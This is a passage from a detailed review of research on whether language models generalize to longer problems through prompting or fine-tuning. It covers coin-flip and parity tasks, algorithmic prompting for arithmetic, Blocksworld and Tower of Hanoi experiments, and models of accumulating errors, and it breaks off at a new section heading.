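Small changes to a prompt can matter even when the wording is ordinary English. Three researchers who worked with Wei and colleagues each wrote solutions for the same coin examples. On problems with two possible flips, LaMDA averaged 99.6% with one set of solutions in its prompt, 77.5% with another and 71.4% with the third. With the two weaker sets, results also varied with the order of the examples, with standard deviations of about 8 and 11 percentage points. The researchers suspect that several examples in a row with the same answer push the model towards that answer. One failed prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do a task from worked examples.

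Anil and colleagues sum up both tasks in a table of six combinations. Their symbols stand for poor, nontrivial and near-perfect performance:

| Method | Short problems | Longer problems | Improves with model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Near perfect | Poor | No |
| Prompting | Poor | Poor | No |
| Fine-tuning and prompting | Near perfect | Poor | No |
| Fine-tuning and scratchpad | Near perfect | Poor | No |
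| Prompting and scratchpad | Nontrivial | Nontrivial | Yes |
| All three | Near perfect | Near perfect, but depends on the task | Yes, strongly |

Only the two combinations that include both worked examples and written steps do well on longer problems. Examples without steps fail even on short problems. Wei and colleagues found the same on coin problems with two possible flips, where LaMDA scored 49.0% when the examples gave only the answers.

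A few entries in the table go beyond the published results. Those results include no separate curves for prompting without a scratchpad, with or without fine-tuning. The curves for all three methods combined don't compare model sizes. "Depends on the task" is also a large qualification, given that there are only two tasks and the method clearly helped on one.

### Infinite data, but only short problems

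Anil and colleagues make their claim about infinite data twice. In the introduction they write that language models can learn certain skills in context rather than by fine-tuning, and in the conclusion that models can learn such skills "better" in context. The introduction's wording could mean that fine-tuning can't teach these skills at all. The coin results contradict that reading, because few-shot fine-tuning did best. The results do support the narrower claim that the model did better on long coin problems with a few worked examples in the prompt than after fine-tuning on short problems without such examples.

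The supply of training problems is unlimited, but all of them are short. If the million parity examples were spread evenly over lengths of 3 to 20 bits, the range given in the paper's appendix, they would include almost every string of up to 13 bits but only about 5% of the 20-bit strings. More data would add the missing strings, but none longer than 20 bits. The coin problems can use endless combinations of names, but their number of flip patterns is also limited.

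Ebrahimi and colleagues, whose experiments are described at the end of the previous section, found that transformers failed even when trained on nearly all the short strings. The result was the same with maximum training lengths of 5, 10, 20 and 30, with three different mixes of lengths, and with addition modulo larger numbers in place of parity. Each time, the researchers used the largest training set available. At twice the maximum training length, the transformers stayed at or near chance, whether they answered directly or wrote ordinary steps first. These were small networks trained from random weights, so the results don't show what a large pretrained model would do. But they make it unlikely that LaMDA failed simply because a million examples were too few.

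The claim goes against the common expectation that training a model on a huge number of correct examples will work at least as well as showing it four in the prompt. It is consistent with the mathematical guarantees described earlier, because they don't cover test problems longer than those in training.

The experiments also do not show how well fine-tuning on long examples would work. For coin flips, a developer could generate long examples with a computer program, which can produce problems of any length with correct solutions. Anil and colleagues are interested in tasks for which long examples are hard to generate and normally scarce. They show that the Archive of Formal Proofs, a library of computer-checked mathematics, has many short proofs and few long ones, and that solutions in MATH, a set of mathematics problems, follow a similar pattern.

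The experiments also did not show that every kind of fine-tuning on short examples must fail. They covered one basic scratchpad format for each task, plus a padded version for parity. When the distractors were masked, a model trained on short strings learned a step that worked at any length. The failure may therefore depend on both the length of the training examples and how they present the steps.

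The strength of the evidence also depends on which results one compares. The most striking contrast is between fine-tuning on a million bit strings, which failed, and prompting with four worked coin problems, which succeeded. But the bit-string models that answered directly had at most half as many parameters as the prompted model, and the coin problems use English sentences, with a number and a name to identify each step. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap.

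The comparison within the coin-flip task keeps the wording fixed. Fine-tuning without examples still did worse than prompting on long problems, so an easier format wasn't enough for it to match prompting. This is the best support for the claim, but it comes from one task, with problems of at most 20 steps. The comparison on programs also keeps the wording fixed, but it gives the claim no such support.

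Even when the wording and the model are the same, the two methods use different information, since the prompt contains a handful of examples and fine-tuning uses a large set of different ones. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen and Chaudhry, 2025) compared the methods on other kinds of task, with the information matched. It found that models can generalize more flexibly from information in the prompt, though not in every case.

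## Arithmetic algorithms written out in the prompt

Each step of the coin problem has only four possible cases, so a few short examples can show all of them. Long addition has many more cases, and the solver has to line up the digits, add each column and pass on a carry. In *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022) wrote out procedures like this in the prompt in much more detail than earlier researchers had, and called the method algorithmic prompting. They used code-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's Codex, without changing its weights. Given three worked additions with answers of at most five digits, the model correctly solved 90.5% of additions with 19-digit answers.

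### Spelling out the carry

One of the three examples is 128 + 367. The scratchpad that Nye and colleagues designed for fine-tuning gives only the result of each column, while the algorithmic prompt also gives the calculation behind it:

| Column | Terse scratchpad | Algorithmic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ones | Answer so far 5, carry 1 | 8 + 7 + 0 = 15. The remainder after dividing by 10 is 5. (15 − 5)/10 = 1, so carry 1. |
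| Tens | Answer so far 95, carry 0 | 2 + 6 + 1 = 9. The remainder is 9. (9 − 9)/10 = 0, so carry 0. |
| Hundreds | Answer so far 495, carry 0 | 1 + 3 + 0 = 4. The remainder is 4. (4 − 4)/10 = 0, so carry 0. |

The formula in the last column gives the right carry for any total, including totals that appear in none of the examples.

Without the formula, the model has to guess the rule from the carries. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the problem with 182 + 376. The ones column (2 and 6) produces no carry, the tens column (8 and 7) produces a carry of 1, and the hundreds column (1 and 3) produces none. Someone who knows addition can see that a column carries when its total reaches ten. But the same three results also fit the rule that a column carries when one digit is odd and the other even, or that the second column always carries. (The paper's own examples of wrong rules have the cases the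 wrong way round, but the point stands.)

Three worked examples rule out some of these guesses but can't cover every case. The additions in the prompt (128 + 367, 9980 + 29 and 802 + 7145) have 11 columns in total, while two digits and an incoming carry can combine in 200 ways. Nye and colleagues trained their models on 100,000 additions, which would include every combination many times, so a model could learn the result of each combination without seeing the rule.

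This difference may explain why the terse scratchpad had some success in fine-tuning but did extremely badly as a prompt. Zhou and colleagues suggest that its rigid layout steers the model away from memorized answers but doesn't make the rule clear enough to follow. Adding each column's sum and the number of digits to the scratchpad greatly improved accuracy, even on problems longer than the examples.

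The algorithmic prompt also makes the right digits easier to find. At each step it lists the remaining digits of both numbers, so 128 becomes 1, 2, 8, then 1, 2, then 1, and the digit needed next is always last in its list. In one test, Zhou and colleagues left out these lists, so the model had to pick out the third digit of the original number, then the second, then the first. In another, they kept the lists but removed the carry formula. Accuracy fell clearly in both tests. The result without the lists is consistent with Ebrahimi, Panchal and Memisevic's argument that language models are bad at finding a token by its position.

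### Results on longer problems

Zhou and colleagues tested addition on about 100 questions at each answer length from 2 to 19 digits. They compared the algorithmic prompt with prompts that gave the same examples followed by only the answers, or by ordinary step-by-step explanations such as 128 + 300 + 67. Another prompt described the method in general terms without a worked example. Accuracy with all of these alternatives fell as the numbers grew.

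They then wrote algorithmic prompts for three other tasks. The table gives the accuracy at one long length for each task, beside that of the best alternative they had:

| Task | Longest example in the prompt | Length tested | Algorithmic prompt | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 5 digits | 19 digits | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| Subtraction | 5 digits | 14 digits | 65.6% | 16.7% |
| Multiplication | 6 digits | 7 digits | 79.7% | 5.5% |
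| Parity | 8 bits | 20 bits | 95.0% | 50.0% |

The multiplication score is much higher than the alternative, but it is weak evidence of length generalization because the test answers were only one digit longer than the longest example. The prompt also relied on Codex's existing ability to multiply a one-digit number by a number of up to three digits, which it has the model do directly. For 128 × 367, the model computes 8 × 367, 2 × 367 and 1 × 367, adds the right number of zeros to each, and sums the results with the addition procedure. In every test problem, at least one of the two numbers was below 1,000.

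For parity, the best alternative to the algorithmic prompt did no better than guessing. LaMDA had beaten guessing at 20 steps, but its problems were stories about a coin, while Codex was given bare lists of bits. The algorithmic prompt removes the first bit from the list at each step, so the next bit the model needs is always at the front. With two examples worked this way, Codex got about 80% of 30-bit lists right.

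A longer prompt alone did not produce these gains. On a mixture of addition and subtraction, Zhou and colleagues filled the same number of tokens with extra examples that gave only the answers, and accuracy did not improve.

If errors were independent, 90.5% accuracy at 19 digits would imply that the model got about 99.5% of columns right, but errors were more common in some columns than in others. Zhou and colleagues checked each part of the model's work on addition and found that it always added the two digits and the carry correctly. In more than half of the wrong solutions, it miscopied the remaining digits of the second number. It also miscounted digits and split numbers into lists incorrectly.

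In most failed solutions, the first error came in an early column, when the lists were longest, rather than in the later columns, which took the model past the number of steps in any example. As with the coin, the model could continue the procedure far beyond its examples, but it was limited by its ability to retrieve the right tokens from a long text.

### Planted errors

Codex's pretraining data presumably included many additions, so the model might have copied only the layout of the examples and filled in the numbers using what it had already learned. Other researchers had found that wrong answers in a prompt's examples hardly affect accuracy on some tasks, which suggests that models sometimes don't use what the examples show.

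To check this, Zhou and colleagues planted errors in the worked additions. They changed the second digit being added in a column and left everything else alone, so that 8 + 7 + 0 = 15 became 8 + 6 + 0 = 15. Accuracy fell slightly when a minority of the steps contained errors and dropped to nearly zero when every step did.

Codex must have been using the details of the worked steps, because a model that ignored them would have done equally well with either prompt. It could apparently disregard a few bad steps if the rest were correct. Its ordinary solutions also suggest that it relied on the steps it wrote, since every intermediate step was right whenever the final answer was. A model that recalled answers without using its written steps would sometimes have made mistakes in them and still answered correctly.

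The experiment is weaker evidence that the model learned addition from the prompt. The altered examples contain false equations, but their totals and final answers are still correct, so a model that imitated them exactly would still have given correct answers. Accuracy may have collapsed because Codex copied the habit of lowering the second digit and then added correctly, getting 14 instead of 15. In that case, it would have taken the sequence of steps from the prompt but the fact that 8 + 6 = 14 from pretraining. This is a guess, because Zhou and colleagues report how often the model was wrong but not which wrong answers it gave.

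Another of their tests shows more directly that the model used both the wording and the worked calculations. They removed most of the English from the addition prompt, leaving symbols and a few keywords such as "Len" for the length of a list and "Max" for the larger of two lengths. Accuracy fell a little. It fell further when they replaced the two keywords with the meaningless strings "VBZ" and "UXO", and a lot when they used "Str" and "Min", which have other meanings in programming. The worked calculations were the same in all three versions, so the model was not reading the procedure only from them.

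### Two procedures in one prompt

The subtraction score in the table comes from a prompt that taught addition and subtraction together, with two examples of addition and four of subtraction, covering the different combinations of positive and negative numbers. Subtraction takes about twice as many steps as addition because the model goes through the columns twice. For 483 − 389, the first pass subtracts each column separately and gives 1, 0 and −6. The second pass works from the right and borrows where necessary, which turns −6 into 4, 0 into 9 and 1 into 0. The answer is 094, or 94.

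Codex chose the right procedure for each question. It did almost as well on addition as with the addition prompt alone, but was less accurate on subtraction. The two sets of examples also helped each other. Subtraction accuracy fell sharply when Zhou and colleagues removed the two addition examples, and recovered when they replaced them with two more subtraction examples. However, the prompt was not easy to write, and the best results required an example of every combination of signs.

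### Word problems and limited space

Addition combined much less well with word problems. Zhou and colleagues took the 108 problems in GSM8K that need only addition and wrote prompts that explained the solutions in ordinary language. In some examples, they inserted the full addition procedure wherever two numbers had to be added. They labeled each example to show whether it used the procedure, and ended the prompt with one of these labels to indicate which style the model should use.

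The model became much worse at working out which numbers to add when the label called for the procedure, but its accuracy hardly changed when the label called for direct calculation, even though the long additions were still in the prompt. Having the model write a short plan first recovered only part of the loss. Zhou and colleagues call this interference. They suspect a conflict between informal reasoning, which draws on pretraining, and a procedure that the model has to follow exactly.

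They then gave the two jobs to separate copies of the model. One reasoned about the word problem and marked each sum it needed, and the other received the sum together with the addition prompt and returned the answer. They tested this on about 50 problems with larger numbers, whose answers averaged seven digits:

| Method | Sets up the problem correctly | Adds correctly | Solves the whole problem |
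|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, ordinary steps | 70.6% | 61.9% | 27.4% |
| Two copies, one with the addition prompt | 57.7% | 98.4% | 55.8% |

Splitting the work doubled the overall score, but marking the sums still made the first copy worse at setting up the problems.

Using two copies also saved space. Code-davinci-002 could handle 8,000 tokens across its prompt and output. Each step of the addition procedure repeats the unused digits and the answer so far, so the length of a solution grows faster than the number of digits. Zhou and colleagues stopped at 19 digits because longer additions began to exceed this limit, and similar limits set the other test lengths in their comparison table, except for parity. Their results therefore don't show where the method would have failed with more space.

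The working for long sums of several numbers often didn't fit in the model's context window. For these, Zhou and colleagues also tried deleting everything the model had written except its last complete step, then running the model again from there. Each step contains everything the next one needs, so the model could continue, and it completed a significant share of the unfinished problems.

### No fine-tuned model to compare

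In their claim, Anil and colleagues compare two ways of teaching a model, but Zhou and colleagues tested only one of them and ran no fine-tuning experiments of their own. The appendix to Zhou and colleagues' paper has a graph of parity accuracy with one curve that, according to the caption, comes from Anil and colleagues' few-shot fine-tuning. That curve is for a different model and method, so it can't show how Codex would have done after ordinary fine-tuning.

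Google Research's *Teaching language models to reason algorithmically*, a plain-language account of the work, attributes failures on longer problems to shortcuts, which are often easier to learn from training data than the true rule. The obvious test would have been to fine-tune Codex on thousands of short additions written in the algorithmic format and then give it long ones.

Such training might have worked better than training on a terse scratchpad, because an explicit carry rule removes the same ambiguity whether a model trains on it or reads it in a prompt. The shrinking lists also keep the needed digits in a predictable place, and fine-tuned models had done far better on parity when the tokens they needed were always next to where they were writing. Later researchers did fine-tune models on written rules.

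The paper supports half of the claim, that a few short examples can teach a model to solve much longer problems if the examples leave little to guess. It provides no evidence for the other half, that fine-tuning on the same material would fail. A computer program could generate as many long training examples as needed, as with coin flips. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a calculator could do the arithmetic, but they are more interested in procedures that no calculator can run, in which some steps call for judgement.

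### Long arithmetic since 2022

The best models now do far better than Codex did, but they still make errors in long arithmetic without tools. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested models on numbers with up to 15 significant digits and told them not to use a calculator. The models did very well on addition, with or without long reasoning. On multiplication, models that used little or no reasoning did very poorly, and none of them averaged more than 60% of the digits right before the first error. Results improved only when models could reason at length. Kreitner and colleagues could not rule out that the commercial models were secretly using tools, so they treat those models' scores as upper limits.

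Reasoning models worked out their own steps, so no one had to write a procedure for them. However, they used roughly 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single calculation, and the upper end is nearly four times as much text as Codex could handle at once.

Without written steps, models fail at multiplication as the numbers get longer. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models get over 90% of three-digit multiplications right when they answer directly, but even the leading models fail at five-digit ones. Small models struggle with shorter problems. In *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026), five open models with up to about 3 billion parameters directly answered nearly 17,000 multiplications, none larger than a three-digit number times a four-digit one, and got between 25% and 61% right.

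Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of addition in *AI-rithmetic*. They tested leading models from 2025 on 100 problems at every length from 1 to 100 digits and told them to write only the answer. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Most models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

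Two kinds of mistake accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors without code, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. One is misalignment, where the model shifts one of the numbers and adds digits from different columns. The other is a wrong carry in a column whose digits add up to exactly 9 or 10. The algorithmic prompt had dealt with misalignment by keeping the next two digits to add at the ends of their lists, and with wrong carries by calculating every carry.

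Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors involved borderline carries. In several models, these errors were distributed roughly as if each borderline column had the same independent risk of error. Most of GPT-5's errors were misalignments, and it did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. It reads digits in groups of three from the left, so at other lengths the last group is shorter.

Newer models do even better. In an informal check updated in June 2026, *LLM Mental Math* (2025) reports that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and xAI's Grok 4.3 got all 35 of their multiplications right, including a product of two nine-digit numbers that each model attempted five times. No model had solved that problem in May 2025, but a rounding error had made the answer key slightly wrong at the time.

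Following a procedure written by someone else is a different skill from doing arithmetic with steps the model chooses itself. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 15 models, from small ones to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, follow a given procedure. Each prompt gave two numbers and a list of operations, such as adding the results of two earlier steps, but no worked example. Average accuracy fell from 63% on lists of 5 steps to 20% on lists of 95.

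Part of that decline may come from the arithmetic, because the result can grow to more than a hundred digits in the versions that use only multiplication. But accuracy on lists of mixed operations also fell by about 24 percentage points when steps could use results from up to seven steps back instead of only the latest one. In many of the failures, the models skipped steps or gave no answer.

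## Block stacking and puzzles, where procedures in the prompt did not extend

Codex could follow a written procedure for addition on numbers much longer than those in its examples. In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) gave models procedures for block stacking, and accuracy fell steeply as the stacks grew, no matter how they explained the procedure. They concluded that models match the pattern of the examples rather than learn a general procedure. Other researchers have since given newer models complete algorithms for puzzles and seen similar failures. But a model may also fail at a long problem because small errors add up or because it reaches its output limit.

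### Five ways to explain a simple task

Blocksworld is an old test problem for planning programs. Lettered blocks stand on a table, singly or in stacks, and a hand moves them one at a time. The hand can pick a block up from the table, put it down there, stack it on another block or unstack it, but it can only move a block with nothing on top. The solver has to list the actions that turn the starting arrangement into a required one.

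Stechly and colleagues concentrated on an easy version they call table-to-stack, in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack. Suppose the goal is C on A, and A on B. The goal doesn't put B on another block, so B is the base. The plan is to pick up A, stack it on B, pick up C and stack it on A. A stack of n blocks takes 2(n − 1) actions, or 38 for 20 blocks, and at each point the solver only has to find the next block in the goal.

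They wrote five prompts, from very general to very specific:

| Prompt | What it contains | Problems it should work for |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | The phrase "let's think step by step" and no examples | Any |
| Progression proof | Examples that describe the blocks before and after each action and explain why the action is allowed | Any planning problem |
| Universal algorithm | Examples that put every block on the table and then build the goal | All of Blocksworld |
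| Stacking | Examples that find the base and add the other blocks in order | Table-to-stack |
| Alphabetical stacking | A shorter version of the stacking examples | Table-to-stack with the blocks in alphabetical order |

The stacking examples used stacks of 2 and 3 blocks, and the test problems required stacks of 3 to 20. A program worked through each plan to check whether it was valid.

### What the prompts achieved

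Stechly and colleagues tested most of the prompts on the same 261 table-to-stack problems. They also tried the stacking examples with only the finished plans and no reasoning.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| Step by step | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Progression proof | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Universal algorithm | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
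| Stacking, plans only | 8.8% | 18.0% | 15.7% |
| Stacking, with reasoning | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

Writing out the procedure made a large difference, especially for GPT-4. The progression proof hardly helped, perhaps because it shows how to check whether an action is allowed but not how to choose one.

On these problems there is nothing to take apart, so the universal algorithm reduces to the stacking prompt's procedure. Stechly and colleagues reasoned that a model that had learned the procedure should do equally well with either prompt. GPT-4 did 8 percentage points worse with the universal algorithm than with the stacking prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo did 3.5 points worse, but Claude 3 Opus did almost 13 points better. These figures don't support the paper's claim that only the most specific prompt came anywhere near the 59.3%.

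The decline with height is better evidence for their view. Accuracy dropped sharply with every prompt as the stacks grew, while an ordinary planning program solved every problem. The paper shows this decline only as curves, but the averages suggest that GPT-4 could solve some stacks taller than the three-block ones in its examples. If the test problems covered all heights evenly, a model that solved everything up to 13 blocks and nothing taller would average 61%. A model that placed each block correctly 95% of the time would also average about 60%, solving 90% of the three-block problems and 38% of the 20-block ones.

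The layout of the examples may also have affected the results. The algorithmic prompt for addition repeated the unused digits at every step, so the model never had to look far back. The stacking examples don't repeat the stack built so far or the blocks still to place, and Stechly and colleagues did not test a version that does. Because they also did no fine-tuning, their results can show limits on what prompts achieve, but not that training would have done better.

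### Coin flips again

Stechly and colleagues also made longer versions of three tasks from earlier research, including the coin problem. Their detailed results agree with the 2022 finding that a prompted model could handle coin problems much longer than its examples, although their abstract appears to contradict it by reporting "similar failure modes" on the three tasks.

Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo three worked examples of the coin problem, with one, two and three people. It made no mistakes on problems with up to four people and only occasional ones after that. Its accuracy first fell below 90% at 31 people, about ten times the length of the longest example, and declined further in tests that went up to 75. Anil and colleagues had tested only up to 20. Stechly and colleagues describe the coin problem as the only one of their three tasks with any hint of generalization.

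The prompts in their appendix have the model count the flips, as Wei and colleagues did, instead of tracking the coin person by person, as Anil and colleagues did. There is no conflict for this difference to explain. It is more surprising that counting worked so well, since with 30 people the model has to pick out and count about 15 flips.

The examples contributed little to this result. On problems with up to 28 people, GPT-4 Turbo averaged 98.9% with the examples, 96.8% with deliberately incorrect examples, and 95.7% with only the instruction to think step by step. It could evidently solve coin problems already, as long as it wrote out its reasoning. In two of the three examples printed in the appendix, the reasoning leads to "no" but the answer given is "yes", so the appendix may show the incorrect set by mistake.

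The second task was to join the last letters of up to 20 words. Accuracy on this task did fall quickly as the number of words grew. The answers to long problems tended to contain the right letters, but in the wrong order or number. Stechly and colleagues take this as a sign that the examples changed only the style of the output. But a model that had learned the procedure and lost its place in the list could make the same mistakes.

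### Perfect steps and failed runs

The third task was arithmetic with nested brackets, such as 6 / (7 − (5)), in which every intermediate result is a single digit from 1 to 9. With worked examples, GPT-4 Turbo averaged 50.4% accuracy on problems with 1 to 29 operations. Only 118 different calculations can occur as single steps, and GPT-4 Turbo and four other models got every one right. Stechly and colleagues concluded that accumulating errors could not explain the wrong answers on full problems, and that the model must have failed to learn the procedure.

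That conclusion doesn't follow, because a step in a long problem involves more than its calculation. The procedure in the examples is to find the innermost brackets, work out their value and copy the rest of the expression with that value in place. Testing 7 − 5 on its own doesn't show whether the model can find the brackets or copy the expression correctly. Codex had made copying errors in long additions.

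Sinha and colleagues tested the same point with their running-total task, in which the model looks up a number for each word and adds it to the total so far. When each turn stood alone, models were almost perfect over long runs at looking up a number and at adding two numbers. When they had to add each new number to their own previous total, accuracy slowly declined, and it declined faster when they also had to look up the number. The prompt contained the whole procedure and all the information the models needed, but they could not reliably keep track of the total.

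A fall in accuracy on long problems therefore has at least three possible explanations, which predict different mistakes:

| Explanation | What a failed solution should look like | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| The model didn't learn the procedure | Steps of the wrong kind, often early on | Clearer instructions or better examples |
| It learned the procedure, but errors accumulated | Mostly correct steps, with a slip somewhere | Less text to search at each step, or a way to catch mistakes |
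| It ran out of room | Correct steps that stop before the end | A higher limit or a shorter format |

### Tower of Hanoi with instructions

In the best-known puzzle experiment of this kind, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering (*The Illusion of Thinking*, 2025). Their main puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver has to move a pile of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

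To move n disks, the solver moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

Accuracy was high with few disks and fell to nearly zero at around eight or nine. Shojaee and colleagues then added the algorithm to the prompt as pseudocode, an outline of a program in near-ordinary language. Accuracy did not improve, and the models failed at about the same number of disks, even though following a given method should take much less work than finding one.

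One possible reason is that the models already knew the algorithm, which is famous, so the prompt added nothing new. Shojaee and colleagues addressed this by repeating the test with a less familiar puzzle, Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides by sliding and jumping. The instructions again made no difference. However, the pseudocode for this puzzle is a trial-and-error search in which the model tries every possible move and goes back when it gets stuck. It never gives the right move, so the model still has to solve the puzzle itself.

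The Hanoi pseudocode determines every move, but it is hard to follow in writing. The procedure calls itself, so a solver with eight disks may have to keep track of eight unfinished copies of it at once. The prompt doesn't show how to write these down, whereas the algorithmic prompt for addition spelled out everything the next step would need. The experiment therefore shows that an outline of an algorithm was not enough for these models, but it doesn't test a fully worked example.

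The collapse also looks sudden partly because difficulty is counted in disks instead of moves. DeepSeek-R1, one of the models, solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. If it made errors at a constant rate, that would mean about one error in every 150 moves. At the same rate, it would solve 43% of puzzles with seven disks and 3% with nine. Its success rate would drop sharply with each added disk, even though it would be no worse at any single move.

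A constant error rate doesn't fit all the results, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first wrong move before move 50 with 12 disks, but after move 100 with 10 disks. If the rate were constant, the first mistake should on average come at about the same move in both cases.

### Running out of room

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short reply drafted mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, argued that the puzzles tested how much a model could write. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk solution but not for the 8,191 of a 13-disk one. Models also sometimes stopped early on purpose. In one output that a social media user posted, the model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

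The token limit can't explain most of the failures. A puzzle with nine disks takes 511 moves, or about 5,000 tokens, and Lawsen accepts that most models failed well before reaching the limit. Shojaee and colleagues removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from a revised version of their paper. They add that the first mistake usually comes early, and with eight disks it came around move 40 of 255. If the limit had only cut an answer short, the moves before the cutoff would have been correct.

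Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, rather than list the moves. Accuracy was very high, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. The models could therefore state the procedure, which counts against the idea that they had never learned it. The test doesn't show whether they could carry it out themselves, because a computer running the program would make the 32,767 moves.

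Lawsen's most damaging criticism concerned another puzzle, in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat. The versions with six or more pairs had no solution, and the models scored zero for not finding one. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those versions. They point out that models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, so the models are unlikely to have failed there because they ran out of room or because small errors built up over many moves.

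### Noise that builds up

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, gave models a Hanoi algorithm that is much easier to follow. To find which disk to move at step n, the model writes n in binary and finds the last 1. Step 12 is 1100 in binary, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. The model doesn't have to remember any unfinished copies of the procedure. Raju and Netrapalli also labelled the disks in random order so that a memorized solution would not work. Accuracy still collapsed as they asked for more moves.

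They explain the collapse by noise in attention. At each step the model should attend to a few tokens and ignore the rest, but its attention is slightly off for every token. In tasks that use the same few symbols over and over, these small deviations tend to push the same way, so they grow with the length of the text. The model writes a wrong token once their sum passes a threshold. If c is the length of the problem, the predicted accuracy is

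γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where Γ is the gamma function, a standard function in statistics, and γ is its incomplete version. The number r measures the noise, and q is roughly the number of wrong directions in which the output could drift. When q is 2, the formula reduces to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). The table compares this case with independent errors, with r and the error rate chosen so that the two agree at length 100:

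| Length | Accumulating noise (q = 2, r = 0.0001) | Independent errors (0.46% per step) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 79% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |

As noise accumulates, performance changes little at first and then falls steeply. It can therefore drop abruptly even when the model applies the same correct procedure at every length.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5. It fitted almost all the results well, while a formula that assumed independent errors did not. The clearest exception was ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors followed no regular pattern. When the prompt made the model use one method, its results fitted the formula. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model had been using different methods at different lengths. This might also explain why Claude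 3.7 Sonnet went wrong sooner with 12 disks than with 10.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can fit for more than one reason, and the researchers did not measure attention inside these models. But another experiment supports their explanation. They had the smaller Gemini model, Flash, rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying them, which labeled each digit with its place. Flash then did better than the larger Pro model with an ordinary prompt. The numbered lines in the coin problem may help for the same reason.

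Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the record and showed that a model's own mistakes can add to the problem. The wrong totals affected even the largest models without long reasoning, although these models were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record contained only correct totals. Showing a smaller model only the most recent turns helped, which is possible in this task because the next step needs only the latest total. *LEAD* (2026) describes a stricter version for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, in which the model sees only the current position and writes one move and the resulting position.

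*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) replaces the constant error rate with a risk of failure that can change at every step. If λₜ is the chance that a run fails at step t after getting through all the earlier steps, the chance of getting through N steps is (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λ_N). The paper cites several results in which this risk appears to rise after an error. In its own mathematical model, success over long runs depends mainly on how often the system detects a mistake and recovers from it.

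### Long procedures in newer models

Reasoning models can carry out much longer procedures than GPT-4 could, but their limits differ widely. When Sinha and colleagues had models add up numbers in a single turn, GPT-5 could add 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written steps, even very large models failed beyond six. Addition is a fairly easy test because the order of the numbers doesn't matter, so the researchers also had models multiply a series of small matrices, where order does matter. No model could multiply even two matrices without written steps, and reasoning again helped substantially.

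Panda and colleagues, whose procedures specify every operation, also checked each step against the model's own earlier results, so that one mistake would not make every later step count as wrong. On average, models that showed their work got through 89% of a short procedure before their first error, but only 28% of a long one. The length limit was probably not the main cause, because the researchers reran any attempt that hit it without an answer, using the longest text the model could handle. The models also rarely recovered from a wrong first answer. Accepting a correct answer anywhere in an attempt, instead of scoring only the first answer, raised average accuracy by about 0.03 percentage points.

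Progress on Blocksworld itself has been much greater. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, since updated with models from 2026), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp wrote 45 new problems with up to 477 blocks. The prompt contained the rules, a list of common mistakes and two solved examples from other kinds of planning problem, but no Blocksworld example. The models could not use tools.

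| Solver | Blocksworld problems solved, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 |
| GPT-5 | 21 |
| Best planning program, with 30 minutes per problem | 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 |

The Gemini models' written reasoning shows that they often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch. Stechly and colleagues had spelled out this universal algorithm for GPT-4, and the Gemini models used it without seeing an example.

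Blocksworld may have appeared in the models' training data. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the names in the problems with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still regularly recognized Blocksworld from its structure. It solved 31 of the disguised problems, while GPT-5 dropped to 12. Across the study's eight kinds of planning problem, disguising the names also made Gemini 3.1 Pro reason at much greater length, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens.

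## Whether the prompt teaches a skill or calls up one already learned

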